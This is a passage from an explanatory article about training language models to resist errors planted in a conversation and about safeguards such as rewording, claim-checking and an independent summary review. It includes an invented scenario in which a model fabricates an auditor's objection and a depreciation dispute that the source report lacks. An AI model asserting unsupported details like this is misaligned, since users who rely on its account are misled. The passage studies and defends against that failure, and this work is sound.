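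Developers can train a model to resist mistakes already in a conversation, much as the NICHD protocol has children practice correcting the interviewer. Nam and colleagues put wrong answers into the transcript, attributed them to the model or the user, and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. They compared this with the same training on clean transcripts.

Across three small models and several tests, training with planted errors raised accuracy by a relative 43% over ordinary training when the transcript contained the model's supposed mistakes, and by 60% when it contained a user's mistake. The gains varied widely. With three earlier mistakes in the transcript, Gemma 2 2B answered 33.8% of graduate-level science questions correctly after training with planted errors, but only 4.0% after ordinary training, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Qwen3 4B gained nothing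 on science and reasoning questions but rose from 47.3% to 65.2% on questions about social situations.

The models trained on one set of questions and often improved on others, so they hadn't just memorized answers. But the benefit did not reliably carry over to conversations where the model makes several attempts of its own. The training helps a model solve problems despite misleading text, but only problems it could already solve without that text. A model's own mistakes are also probably harder for it to dismiss than planted ones.

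Training of this kind could also make a model too ready to ignore earlier replies that were right, as Cheng and colleagues found in their own training. Users can't apply this safeguard themselves, but once a developer had built it in, they wouldn't have to do anything extra for each message.

### The second auditor with safeguards in place

The conversation about the auditor can go differently at several points. (The outcomes are invented, like the example itself, and any of the safeguards could fail.)

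A user types, "Why did the second auditor object?" Rewording software changes this to "Does the report mention a second auditor, and does it describe an objection?" The model replies that the report names only one auditor. The software removes the suggestion before the model receives the question, so the other safeguards aren't needed here.

If the rewording fails and the model answers that the dispute was over depreciation, software searches the report for the answer's main claims. It finds neither a second auditor nor an objection, so it adds a note beside the answer: "Not in the report. The report names one auditor." The false detail is still in the transcript, but the note gives the model a reason not to treat it as established and makes clear that the report contains no objection to explain.

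Without such a check, the user reaches turn 4 and asks for the letter. A filter that hides the model's earlier replies would stop the model from reusing the depreciation schedule, but the objection would remain in the user's own messages. The model should therefore ask what the objection was and where the user read about it. If the user answers "You told me," the source label for that claim is still the model's guess, however many times the user and the model have repeated it. The user's praise after the letter doesn't change that label either.

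By turn 9, the user wants a summary. A fresh copy of the model gets the report and the draft summary, but not the conversation, and lists every statement in the summary that the report doesn't support. This can keep the original model's mistake out of the permanent record. If the user has already sent the letter, the summary should also say so, name who received it, and state that nobody raised the objection it answers.
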